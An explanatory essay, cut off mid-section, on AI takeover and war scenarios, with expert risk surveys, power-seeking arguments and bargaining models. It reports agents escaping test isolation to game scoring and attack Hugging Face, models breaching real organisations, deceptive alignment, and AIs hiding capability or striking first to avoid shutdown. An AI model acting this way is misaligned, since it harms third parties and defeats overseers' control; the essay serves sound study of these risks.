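# Will machines wage war on humanity, and will people keep control or become economically useless?

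## What exactly is being claimed, and by whom?

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do things that used to take human thought, such as writing, planning or recognising a face. Long before such systems existed, people were predicting that machines would fight their makers, rule them or take their work. For most of the time since, these predictions came from satirists, playwrights and a few scientists, but by 2026 some of the people who build AI were making them too. Not everyone predicts the same thing, and evidence for one prediction is often not evidence for another.

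Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the whole range of economically valuable work that people do. Other definitions circulate, and the choice affects which systems count as AGI. When the outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, it defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. By that definition, 22.3 per cent of them thought AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. AI Impacts, a Californian group that surveys AI researchers, set a harder standard in the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Its term, "high-level machine intelligence", requires that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that drafts excellent contracts but cannot lay bricks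 might meet the Cybernews definition but would certainly not meet the AI Impacts one.

Compute is the computing capacity available to train AI (to build a system by adjusting it on large amounts of data) and then to run it. Engineers measure it as a rate, in operations per second, or as a total number of operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at full capacity for 100 days, perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Compute matters to the argument because it depends on physical chips, which someone has to buy and power. An outsider can count chips much more easily than measure intelligence.

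Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that differ from what its makers or users intend. It can happen even if nobody means harm, because developers do not write a modern system's goals directly. They reward some behaviour in training and discourage other behaviour, and the system may end up with a goal that is close to the intended one but not the same. Misuse is a different problem, because a system that helps a criminal is doing what its user wants.

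### From Butler to Hinton

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler applied Darwin's ideas to steam engines and watches. He argued that machines were improving far faster than animals ever had, that people were doing the breeding for them, and that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He called for an immediate "war to the death" against every machine, though it is hard to tell how far he was joking. One of the earliest texts in this tradition therefore calls for people to start a war against machines.

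Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. In the play, a factory first sells artificial workers so cheaply that human workers become superfluous. People stop having children, and governments arm the robots and use them as soldiers. The robots then revolt and kill everyone except one man, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

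In a talk in Manchester in 1951, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage one would have to "expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He did not predict a war. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and that machines will become more intelligent than people and so dominate them. In *Homo Deus* (published in English in 2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote of a "useless class" of people who are unemployable, and not just unemployed, because algorithms outperform them at everything they could offer.

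Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the bluntest modern version of the claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superhuman AI built with present methods, and they think humanity would lose any contest with it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, is less certain. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also said nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

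Hinton was speaking in the same week that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of recklessness. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, backed him up and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Soon afterwards the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of the big laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the chance of extinction was at least 10 per cent, a number he finds absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník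 velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, includes Palisade's own caution that it found people through its contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

### Four claims

Butler, Turing and Harari make different predictions. This history includes at least four claims, any of which could come true without the others.

AI systems might fight people without states going to war over AI, and without people losing control or becoming economically useless. Suppose that a misaligned system copies itself out of a company's data centre and attacks power grids to keep its pursuers busy, but loses after three weeks because governments work together to shut it down. People still run the world and return to jobs that pay the same as before.

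People might fight each other over AI, with the machines doing nothing on their own account. Yudkowsky supplied the materials for an example in 2023, when he wrote in *Time* that countries which break limits on compute should face data centres "destroyed by air strike", in the words that International Business Times quotes. If one nuclear power acted on that advice and another shot back, there would be a war about AI in which no AI system had disobeyed anybody. (Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, has predicted a war between people who want to build godlike machines and people who want to stop them.)

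People might lose control without any violence. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit called Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times that as AI automates more of the economy "we are handing over more and more power to it". If that continues, ministers could end up signing what AI systems draft because no person understands the electricity market any more, and eventually no election result would change what the systems do. Many people might still earn good salaries, if only because the law requires a human signature. Researchers call the slow version of this loss of control "gradual disempowerment".

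Human work might lose its economic value while everything else goes well. Obedient machines could do every job for less than it costs to feed a person, while elected governments tax the machines' owners and pay everyone a comfortable income. People would live in peace and voters would remain in control, even though an hour of human labour would sell for almost nothing. This scenario is logically consistent, though voters might not keep their power for long.

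One of these outcomes can lead to another, as in Čapek's play, where people lose their work before the robots revolt. But each such link needs its own argument. Falling pay for programmers is not evidence of a coming revolt, and an AI system breaking out of a test is not evidence about wages.

Extinction is one possible result of the four items on this list, rather than a separate item. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines it strictly as no living members of *Homo sapiens* remaining. A catastrophe that killed billions or caused civilisation to collapse would not meet that definition unless something else then wiped out the survivors. A war with machines could therefore be appalling without ending the species, and people could lose control permanently without anyone dying.

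### The film version

In *The Terminator* (1984) and the many stories it influenced, a machine intelligence decides that people are the enemy and wants them dead. Both sides have armies, and they fight for years in a war that people have a chance of winning.

Most worried researchers instead fear an unintended loss of control as people let AI do more on its own, according to the Los Angeles Times. Someone sets a goal, and the system takes dangerous or illegal steps to reach it, harming people as a by-product. A small real case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that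 about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and game it.

The expected course of events also differs. In the International Business Times report, Hinton lists biological and computer viruses, cyberattacks and "complete chaos just by talking to people" as possible means. None of these needs an army or a front line, and some could be over quickly. He does not rule out intent, and speaks of other ways AI could get rid of people "if it wanted to". Hatred is mostly absent from the researchers' version, though a system might still attack on purpose because people stood between it and some other goal.

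### How many experts share the worry?

For some years the standard figures came from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In 2023 the team, led from AI Impacts, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered. Each respondent gave a probability for the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the team randomly varied the rest of the question, using three versions that AI Impacts describes in its methods *FAQ*.

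| Rest of the question | Median answer, 2023 |
|---|---|
| caused by "future AI advances" | 5% |
| caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 10% |
| caused by "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 5% |

The respondents' median probability for "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5 per cent. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Even so, Grace and colleagues found that 68 per cent thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones.

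In the table, respondents gave catastrophe from failing to control AI twice the probability of catastrophe from AI advances in general. These group answers are inconsistent, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to catastrophe. Different people answered the two versions of the question, so no individual need have contradicted themselves.

AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The fullest press account is Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from Hungary. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10 per cent, of which it analysed 1,580. The median answer to the plain "future AI advances" question had doubled to 10 per cent. The mean rose far less, from 16.2 per cent in 2023 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) to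 18.3 per cent. Because people favour round numbers, a fairly modest shift from "5" to "10" can double the median, so opinion probably moved less than the doubling suggests. Across the three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents answered at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent answered at least 25 per cent.

The spread of the answers matters as much as the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that the lower quartile in 2024 was 1 per cent and the upper quartile 25 per cent, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That is slightly overstated, but these answers offer no consensus for a non-expert to defer to.

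Worried researchers may be more likely to answer such surveys. AI Impacts has a fairly good reply, though it is defending its own work. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines produced the same 5 per cent median as everyone else. Still, about 85 per cent of those invited in 2023 did not respond, and about 90 per cent in 2024. The 2024 sample probably also under-represents the leading companies, whose researchers now publish less at the venues from which the team drew its names.

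O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for a probability, arguing that it treats them as prophets and hides how unsure they are and how much their views vary. In mid-2024 they instead asked an open question about what one thing worried researchers most about AI. Of more than 4,000 respondents, only 3 per cent named existential risk, while 11 per cent named malicious use, 7 per cent jobs, and 4 per cent alignment and control. One respondent dismissed the rogue machine of the films and worried about people deploying much stupider AI for their own benefit. The response rate was low here too, at about 4 per cent (4,260 usable answers from 99,516 invitations).

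The two teams' results conflict less than the teams themselves do. A person can think extinction 10 per cent likely and still worry more about fake videos. In the AI Impacts survey itself, according to Portfolio, 83 per cent of respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI that makes false information easier to spread, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Around 70 per cent were worried about growing inequality.

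*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also covers unemployment. For this paper, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. They put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10 per cent or more for 18 of them if things continue as they are. The chance stayed above 10 per cent for inequality and unemployment, and for the centralisation of power, even assuming practical countermeasures. However, the threshold for catastrophe was much lower here. It included, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion, and a single bad hurricane can do $100 billion of damage.

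Surveys of this kind show that people within the field worry too, and AI Impacts gives this as a main reason for running them. But they are a poor guide to the size of the risk, because AI researchers are not necessarily experts on war or politics, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In an earlier study by Karger and colleagues, which AI Impacts discusses, people first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. The result may not replicate, but so large a difference suggests that people did not have a firm estimate in mind.

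The figures also can't be used to decide between the four claims. The question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts concedes that literal extinction accounts for an unknown, possibly low, share of the answers. None of the question's three versions mentions war. Newspaper headlines in January 2024 left out disempowerment. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, they were variations on a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

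Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10.0 per cent, with far less spread than among human experts. He does not count this as independent confirmation of the 10 per cent figure, since the models probably echo their training data, including published expert polls. People read those polls too, so some of the agreement among people may have the same source.

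## Why would AI systems come into conflict with people?

According to the standard argument, AI systems could come into conflict with people even without hating them. Companies build systems that pursue goals because they are useful, but training does not set those goals exactly. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown. People own the resources and can shut the system down, so a capable system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to work against them.

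### From useful tool to rival

A program that can take an objective, such as raising a factory's output, and work out the steps itself saves its owner more labour than one that only answers questions, because nobody has to decide what to ask next. Companies therefore have a financial reason to build such programs. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives one of the most careful accounts of the danger this could create. Carlsmith worries about systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to represent how gaining or losing power would affect those plans.

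Training can fail to instill the intended goal, because developers have to reward something they can measure, and a system can score well on that measure without doing what they wanted. One system that earned points for hitting green blocks along a boat race course learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Another, trained on human ratings to grasp objects, learned to position its hand so that it only looked to the raters as if it was grasping them. Carlsmith accepts that such faults are generally easy to fix in weak systems. They get harder to anticipate as systems find strategies that people would not have thought of, but finding such strategies is also what makes the systems useful.

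Even with a perfect measure of good behaviour, training could produce a system with the wrong goal, because it keeps whatever scores well, and a system can score well for the wrong reason. Suppose developers train a program to find its way out of mazes, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The program may have learned to look for green arrows, and nobody will find out until it enters a maze where the arrow is somewhere else. Evolution produced a similar mismatch in people. It favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but people inherited a liking for sex and status, and they now use contraception to have sex without having children. Greater intelligence does not correct a system's goal. A system that had learned to pursue green arrows could understand very well what its makers mean by good behaviour, and behave well for as long as that brought it green arrows.

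Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" would have certain drives, including self-protection, guarding their goals against modification, and acquiring resources. By drives, Omohundro meant tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form, the thesis of instrumental convergence. Under this thesis, a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because they raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals. Bostrom's list contains self-preservation, preservation of goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For example, a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would have a use for a power station, because with more electricity it could calculate more digits.

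In a small demonstration, OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders even locked away a ramp they had no direct use for, because the seekers could use it to get in. Carlsmith points out that this world was very simple and that nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour.

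Many AI failures do not involve a conflict with people. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its goals, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. People may suffer, but engineers can repair the fault. It becomes a different kind of problem if the system resists the repair or breaks into other computers for more computing power. Even nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up, does not actively resist the cleanup. Such a clash of interests need not end in a fight, since both sides might prefer a bargain.

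### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises, all with a deadline of 2070, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true. "Existential catastrophe" here means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, which could happen without extinction.

| Premise | Probability | Running product | Running product, taking the first premise as true |
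|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 100% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 32% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 20.8% |
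| This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 7.9% |

The product is about 5 per cent. The first factor, a 2021 forecast of technical progress, is the one most obviously due for revision. Anyone who is sure that such systems will be feasible by 2070 can replace its 65 per cent with 100, which raises the result to about 8 per cent. The new figure still relies on Carlsmith's 2021 judgements about how people would handle the systems. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, in a note that gives no new figures for the separate premises.

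These numbers are best read as one careful person's judgment at the time. Carlsmith calls them unstable, and when he used low and high guesses for each premise, the product ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. He also admits that the people he discussed the subject with most were largely already worried about it.

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises can also bias the answer downwards. People hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, so each extra step shrinks the product. They may also judge later steps without fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, most people would have less confidence that humanity could contain them. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5 per cent, but he doubted the check was worth much because he was so used to the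 original six.

In the online discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger objected that its low estimate of the risk was far too confident. It seemed to him that catastrophe would happen unless there were exciting surprises. Carlsmith instead treated catastrophe as a very specific story that many things could interrupt. Much of the difference between low and high estimates comes from whether people treat catastrophe as the default outcome.

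### Would an unknown goal lead to a grab for power?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tentatively outlined an argument that the "default outcome" of creating a machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe. In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) tested that suggestion with decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice.

Gallow starts from a gap in the reasoning, which is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with his aims, but he is not trying to become a billionaire, because he values the time more and would probably fail. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* distinguishes the same two claims in Bostrom's 2012 formulation. Carlsmith's report contains a possible reply. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar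 cheque, and a sufficiently capable system might gain power as easily as that. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so nobody can assume the drawbacks are small for an agent whose desires are unknown. That answer seems too quick, because the risk of failure matters to an agent with almost any goal, and ability reduces that risk.

Gallow's main result concerns an imagined superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. Each way the world could turn out gets a number for how strongly Sia desires it. The numbers are independent of each other, have the same expected value, and are as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it. Sia is therefore exactly as likely to prefer one action as another, even if the two actions are seizing a power station and leaving it alone.

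Some biases do appear when Sia has more than two options or makes several decisions in a row. It leans towards actions that leave less to chance (for this result, Gallow also assumes that the numbers follow a bell curve), towards keeping its present desires, and towards actions that allow more choices later.

A simple game shows why Sia tends to prefer options that leave it later choices. Suppose there are ten prizes, one a day, and Sia can either take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If its desires for all ten come from the same distribution, the first prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it waits nine times in ten. Similar reasoning applies to keeping its desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between two outcomes, and changing its desires now would settle that choice in advance. If it keeps its desires, it gets the better of two outcomes instead of just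 one. If it rates the three possibilities at random, it will prefer to keep its desires two times in three.

These biases differ greatly from Bostrom's list. The bias toward having later choices would make Sia more likely to play Russian roulette if surviving a round brought another decision and the safe option ended the game. A bias can also make a choice more likely without making it likely. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but supports Bostrom's conclusion weakly at best.

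Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that being rational about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals. One critic, in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, replied that developers will probably build systems that judge the whole future by their present values. People roughly do this, and current AI systems seem to do it a little too. Such a system would have a reason to resist changes to its values even if rationality alone did not require it to.

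The same kind of reply limits how reassuring Gallow's result is. He grants the random desires only for the sake of argument, and companies do not choose goals at random. They have long projects, such as running factories, and Carlsmith expects them to want systems that pursue long-term aims. Money and continued operation are useful for most such aims. But training also discourages power-seeking, because developers penalise any grab for power that they can see. Nobody can work out from first principles which influence is stronger, and Gallow ends by calling for empirical work.

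### Half-hearted agents and small errors

Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, objects to the basic argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) on the grounds that pursuing a goal is a matter of degree. An ordinary thermostat is at one end of the scale, and towards the other is a machine that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. She imagines systems somewhere between them that behave like a person trying to make Walmart profitable. They forecast and plan, but they do not seize every conceivable means to profit, because their designers did not make them behave that way. Customers might well prefer such systems, because if single-minded pursuit of a goal is as destructive as the argument implies, milder versions of it should cause trouble for the user long before they threaten anyone else.

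Grace also questions how large an error in an AI system's goals would have to be to cause disaster, since people mostly live with differences in their values. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so that a future designed without allowance for boredom, for example, might consist of one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace compares this to drawing a face without a nose, which a child working from memory might do but image generators trained on photographs almost never do. If AI systems learn values as well as they learn faces, the remaining errors may be tolerable. Some wrong goals may also be too short-term to matter, since a program whose only goal is to win a timed chess game should not spend the time accumulating resources.

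Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that each of Grace's objections is either addressed by existing work or avoided by a slightly different version of the argument for AI risk. They think current methods of aligning AI with human aims are probably insufficient. The hardest case for Grace is one she raises herself, in which a system understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goal until it is free to pursue another. Its good behaviour in training would not reveal its real goal, which could be almost anything.

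One of her sketches is also out of date. In it, customers mostly want systems that turn an input into an output, such as image generators, and only a few systems try to bring about an outcome. By July 2026, OpenAI was running hundreds of agents in a single test. The Walmart sketch has held up better, because even in an economy full of agents, few of them might pursue anything single-mindedly.

### Do language models have goals of their own?

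Today's agents run on language models, which first learn to predict text. On one view, a language model has no stable goals, because it can write as an honest person in one conversation and as a swindler in the next, depending on its instructions. It would therefore have no lasting goal that gaining power would help it achieve. Grace guessed in 2022 that the training methods of the time produced something closer to a collection of reflexes than to an agent that relentlessly pursues goals, though she added that the concern was not about then-current systems.

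Carlsmith shares some of the unease. He thinks this part of the argument is one of the most likely places for abstract words such as "planning" to mislead, and he offers a version that avoids them. Suppose a system reliably brings about a certain kind of result in many complicated situations. If gaining power would bring about that result in a new situation, and the system's behaviour carries over to it, then we should expect the system to gain power there. The main doubt in this version is whether the behaviour carries over, which is less likely if developers trained the system to get its results without visibly trying to gain power.

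If language models lack lasting aims, they are unlikely to plot against people over decades, but they could still do damage while pursuing a temporary goal. An agent given several days to complete a task has an objective for those days.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

None of the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 is evidence that a system wanted to harm people as an end in itself. Other explanations fit better, though they vary by incident. The system might have had a drive for power, it might have been trying to get a high test score, or its developers might have set up the test badly.

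The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case. OpenAI first reported that its agents were trying to get the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, a standard set of test problems, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In August, METR and Redwood Research found that the agents were mainly trying to game the scoring, a finding that rests on the agents' own written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that some agents gave other reasons, such as finding particular solutions or getting access to shared resources.

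The agents were therefore mainly trying to get a high score, and the faulty set-up contributed, since proper isolation would have contained them. Omohundro's argument still fits their methods, because they sought access that nobody had granted them as a means to another goal. This is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. If agents sought power in the stronger sense, they would collect access that had no bearing on the test, or keep it after the test was over. The investigators looked almost entirely at a single week, so they could say little about behaviour over longer periods. Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of motive, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its behaviour.

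Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company had misconfigured the tests, which is the most natural explanation for the breaches. In many hacking tests, the whole task is to break in, so a system that can reach a real company because of a set-up error may attack it while following its instructions. The Decoder notes that Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped from isolation to cheat at tasks, and those cases look more like attempts to get a higher score.

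The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions, all in 10 of its 122 test runs. The counts don't show whether the systems overstepped their instructions to gain power or to finish the task.

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra reveals even less about motive. OpenAI shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Exceeding that scope could mean seizing a server or tidying a file that nobody asked the model to touch. OpenAI's decision, like the pauses in training that followed other incidents, is evidence of how seriously the company took the problem.

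METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants the companies to log such cases systematically and to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones, including how training and deployment conditions gave rise to them. It says independent researchers should ideally conduct these investigations, or at least review them.

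## If interests clash, would it come to war?

Two sides can want incompatible things for decades without fighting, as most rival states do. Political scientists have long studied why only a minority of disputes become wars, and a few researchers now apply their answers to AI. These researchers treat a war with machines as a failure to reach a deal, and they ask why a deal might be harder to reach with AI systems than with another country.

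### The deal that both sides should prefer

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why wars happen when both sides would do better to agree on the final outcome in advance and avoid the loss of lives and money. In his example, two parties are dividing $100. If they cannot agree, they can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each of them on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both should prefer any split in which each gets more than $30. Greed alone therefore does not explain a war between rational opponents, because something must also have kept them from agreeing on one of these splits.

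Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, applied this bargaining model to a conflict between people and AI systems with roughly human abilities. In his version, war destroys part of the disputed good and the winner gets the rest. Call the AI side A and the people B. If p is A's chance of winning and d is the share of the good that war destroys, A can expect p(1 − d) from fighting and will not accept less. B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d), so the most it will let A have is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). With an even chance of winning and a war that destroys a fifth of the good, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 of the good is then better for both than war. (The manuscript of Goldstein's paper gives the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is actually the least that B will accept for itself.)

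This bargaining range is exactly d wide, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Its width does not depend on p, so even a very strong AI side would have something to gain from a deal. But peace in this model means only that nobody fights, and people might not like the terms. If A had a 99 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 1 per cent of the good, people could bargain for between 1 and 2 per cent of it.

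The result needs few assumptions. One is that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Another is that the sides can divide the good, or make up for an uneven division with money or concessions elsewhere. Fearon thinks they usually can, and mentions Mafia families that used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Computing power is one of the things people and AI systems are most likely to compete for, and it is easy to divide because a data centre can rent it out by the hour.

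Goldstein argues that three problems that still lead states to war would be unusually bad between people and AI. The sides may disagree about who would win, the balance of power may shift, and they may lack shared limits on how to fight. These problems raise the risk of war without making it certain. *War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon, compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The bargaining model can help identify what would make a war with AI more or less likely, but it can't be expected to give a probability.

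### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose A thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, while B thinks A's chance is 40 per cent. War would again destroy a fifth of the good. A demands at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, but B will concede at most 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52, so no deal exists that both prefer to fighting. In general, no such deal exists if A's estimate of its chances exceeds B's estimate of them by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the good that war would destroy. That threshold is 0.25 here. If war would destroy 5 per cent of the good, a gap of just over five percentage points is enough to rule out a deal. If war would destroy half, no gap is large enough.

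Goldstein thinks the odds of winning would be hard to judge, for several reasons. Nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice benchmark into a chance of winning a war. AI systems would have an odd mix of strengths and weaknesses (nerve gas would not affect them, for example), and they would make decisions much faster than people. Even their developers understand little about how they arrive at their plans. There has also never been a war of this kind to learn from.

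However, two sides can find an outcome hard to predict without disagreeing about it. If both are equally unsure and settle on 50 per cent, the bargaining range does not change. Goldstein acknowledges this and gives reasons why their estimates would differ. People and AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, each side has a reason to bluff, and people may be overconfident because they think of AI as a docile tool. Such overconfidence could prevent a deal. If people are certain of winning, they will concede at most 0.2 of the good, but an AI side that gives itself a 30 per cent chance will demand at least 0.24.

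Bluffing matters because, without it, the two sides could tell each other what they know about their chances in a war. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Fearon writes, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. The Japanese had better intelligence about the Russians and knew how much their own army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have revealed the plan. An AI system that had found a way into a country's power grid would face the same difficulty, because engineers would close the hole as soon as the system proved it had access.

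Goldstein says he assumes that both sides act mostly rationally. Human overconfidence does not fit that assumption, and neither does reaching different conclusions from the same evidence, under Fearon's strict definition of rationality. This is a flaw more in his presentation than in his warning. Fearon suggests that limited reasoning may cause more of these disagreements than secret information does.

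### A rival that keeps getting stronger

Two sides can agree exactly on the odds of winning and still go to war if those odds are about to change. Suppose people and AIs bargain in two rounds, with one unit of a good to divide in each. War destroys a tenth of the good, and whoever wins a war in the first round keeps what is left in both rounds. The AI side is growing stronger relative to people, but people make the offers, which gives them the best terms possible.

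Suppose the AI side would win a war today with a probability of 0.2. If people attack now, they can expect 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 per round, or 1.44 in total. If they wait, they can get at most the whole unit in the first round. The AI side would accept getting nothing in that round, because an early war is worth only 0.36 to it in total and it expects more than that from the second round. In the second round, people have to offer the AI side what it could get by fighting then.

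| AI side's chance of winning in round two | What people must then offer it | People's total from peace, at most | People's total from war now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1 + 0.55 = 1.55 | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 + 0.19 = 1.19 | 1.44 |

People do better by keeping the peace if the AI side's chance rises only to 0.5, but by attacking at once if it rises to 0.9. Attacking becomes the better choice at about 0.62.

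Such a war is wasteful. If the AI side kept a promise to take only 0.5 in the second round, people would get 1.5 in total and the AI side 0.5, so both would do better than in an early war. But the AI side could get 0.81 in the second round, and nothing would hold it to its promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon points out that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no later attack.

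People could "attack" simply by shutting the AI systems down and deleting them while that is still possible. AIs that expected this would have a reason to strike first, or to hide how fast they were improving.

Goldstein expects AI to gain power quickly. Systems improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more data and compute, and some abilities have appeared suddenly in larger models. AI systems also increasingly help build better AI systems, which could speed up progress. Sudden jumps are more dangerous than steady growth because steady growth gives the sides time to adjust their terms. This is the strongest part of Goldstein's case, since it does not depend on anyone making a mistake.

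Some bargains would shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because the Finns believed Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in disputes over whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether people keep an off-switch. He thinks self-improvement allows no obvious compromise, but that seems too pessimistic. Fearon notes that this kind of war requires even the smallest feasible concession to change the odds of winning greatly. People could grant extra computing power a little at a time and watch the results, though this would fail if a small addition produced a sudden leap. Control of an off-switch would be much harder to give up gradually.

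### Limits on how to fight

Goldstein's remaining worry is how far a war would escalate once it began. He models the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, a game in which both sides do best by cooperating but neither wants to cooperate alone. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the side choosing the row.

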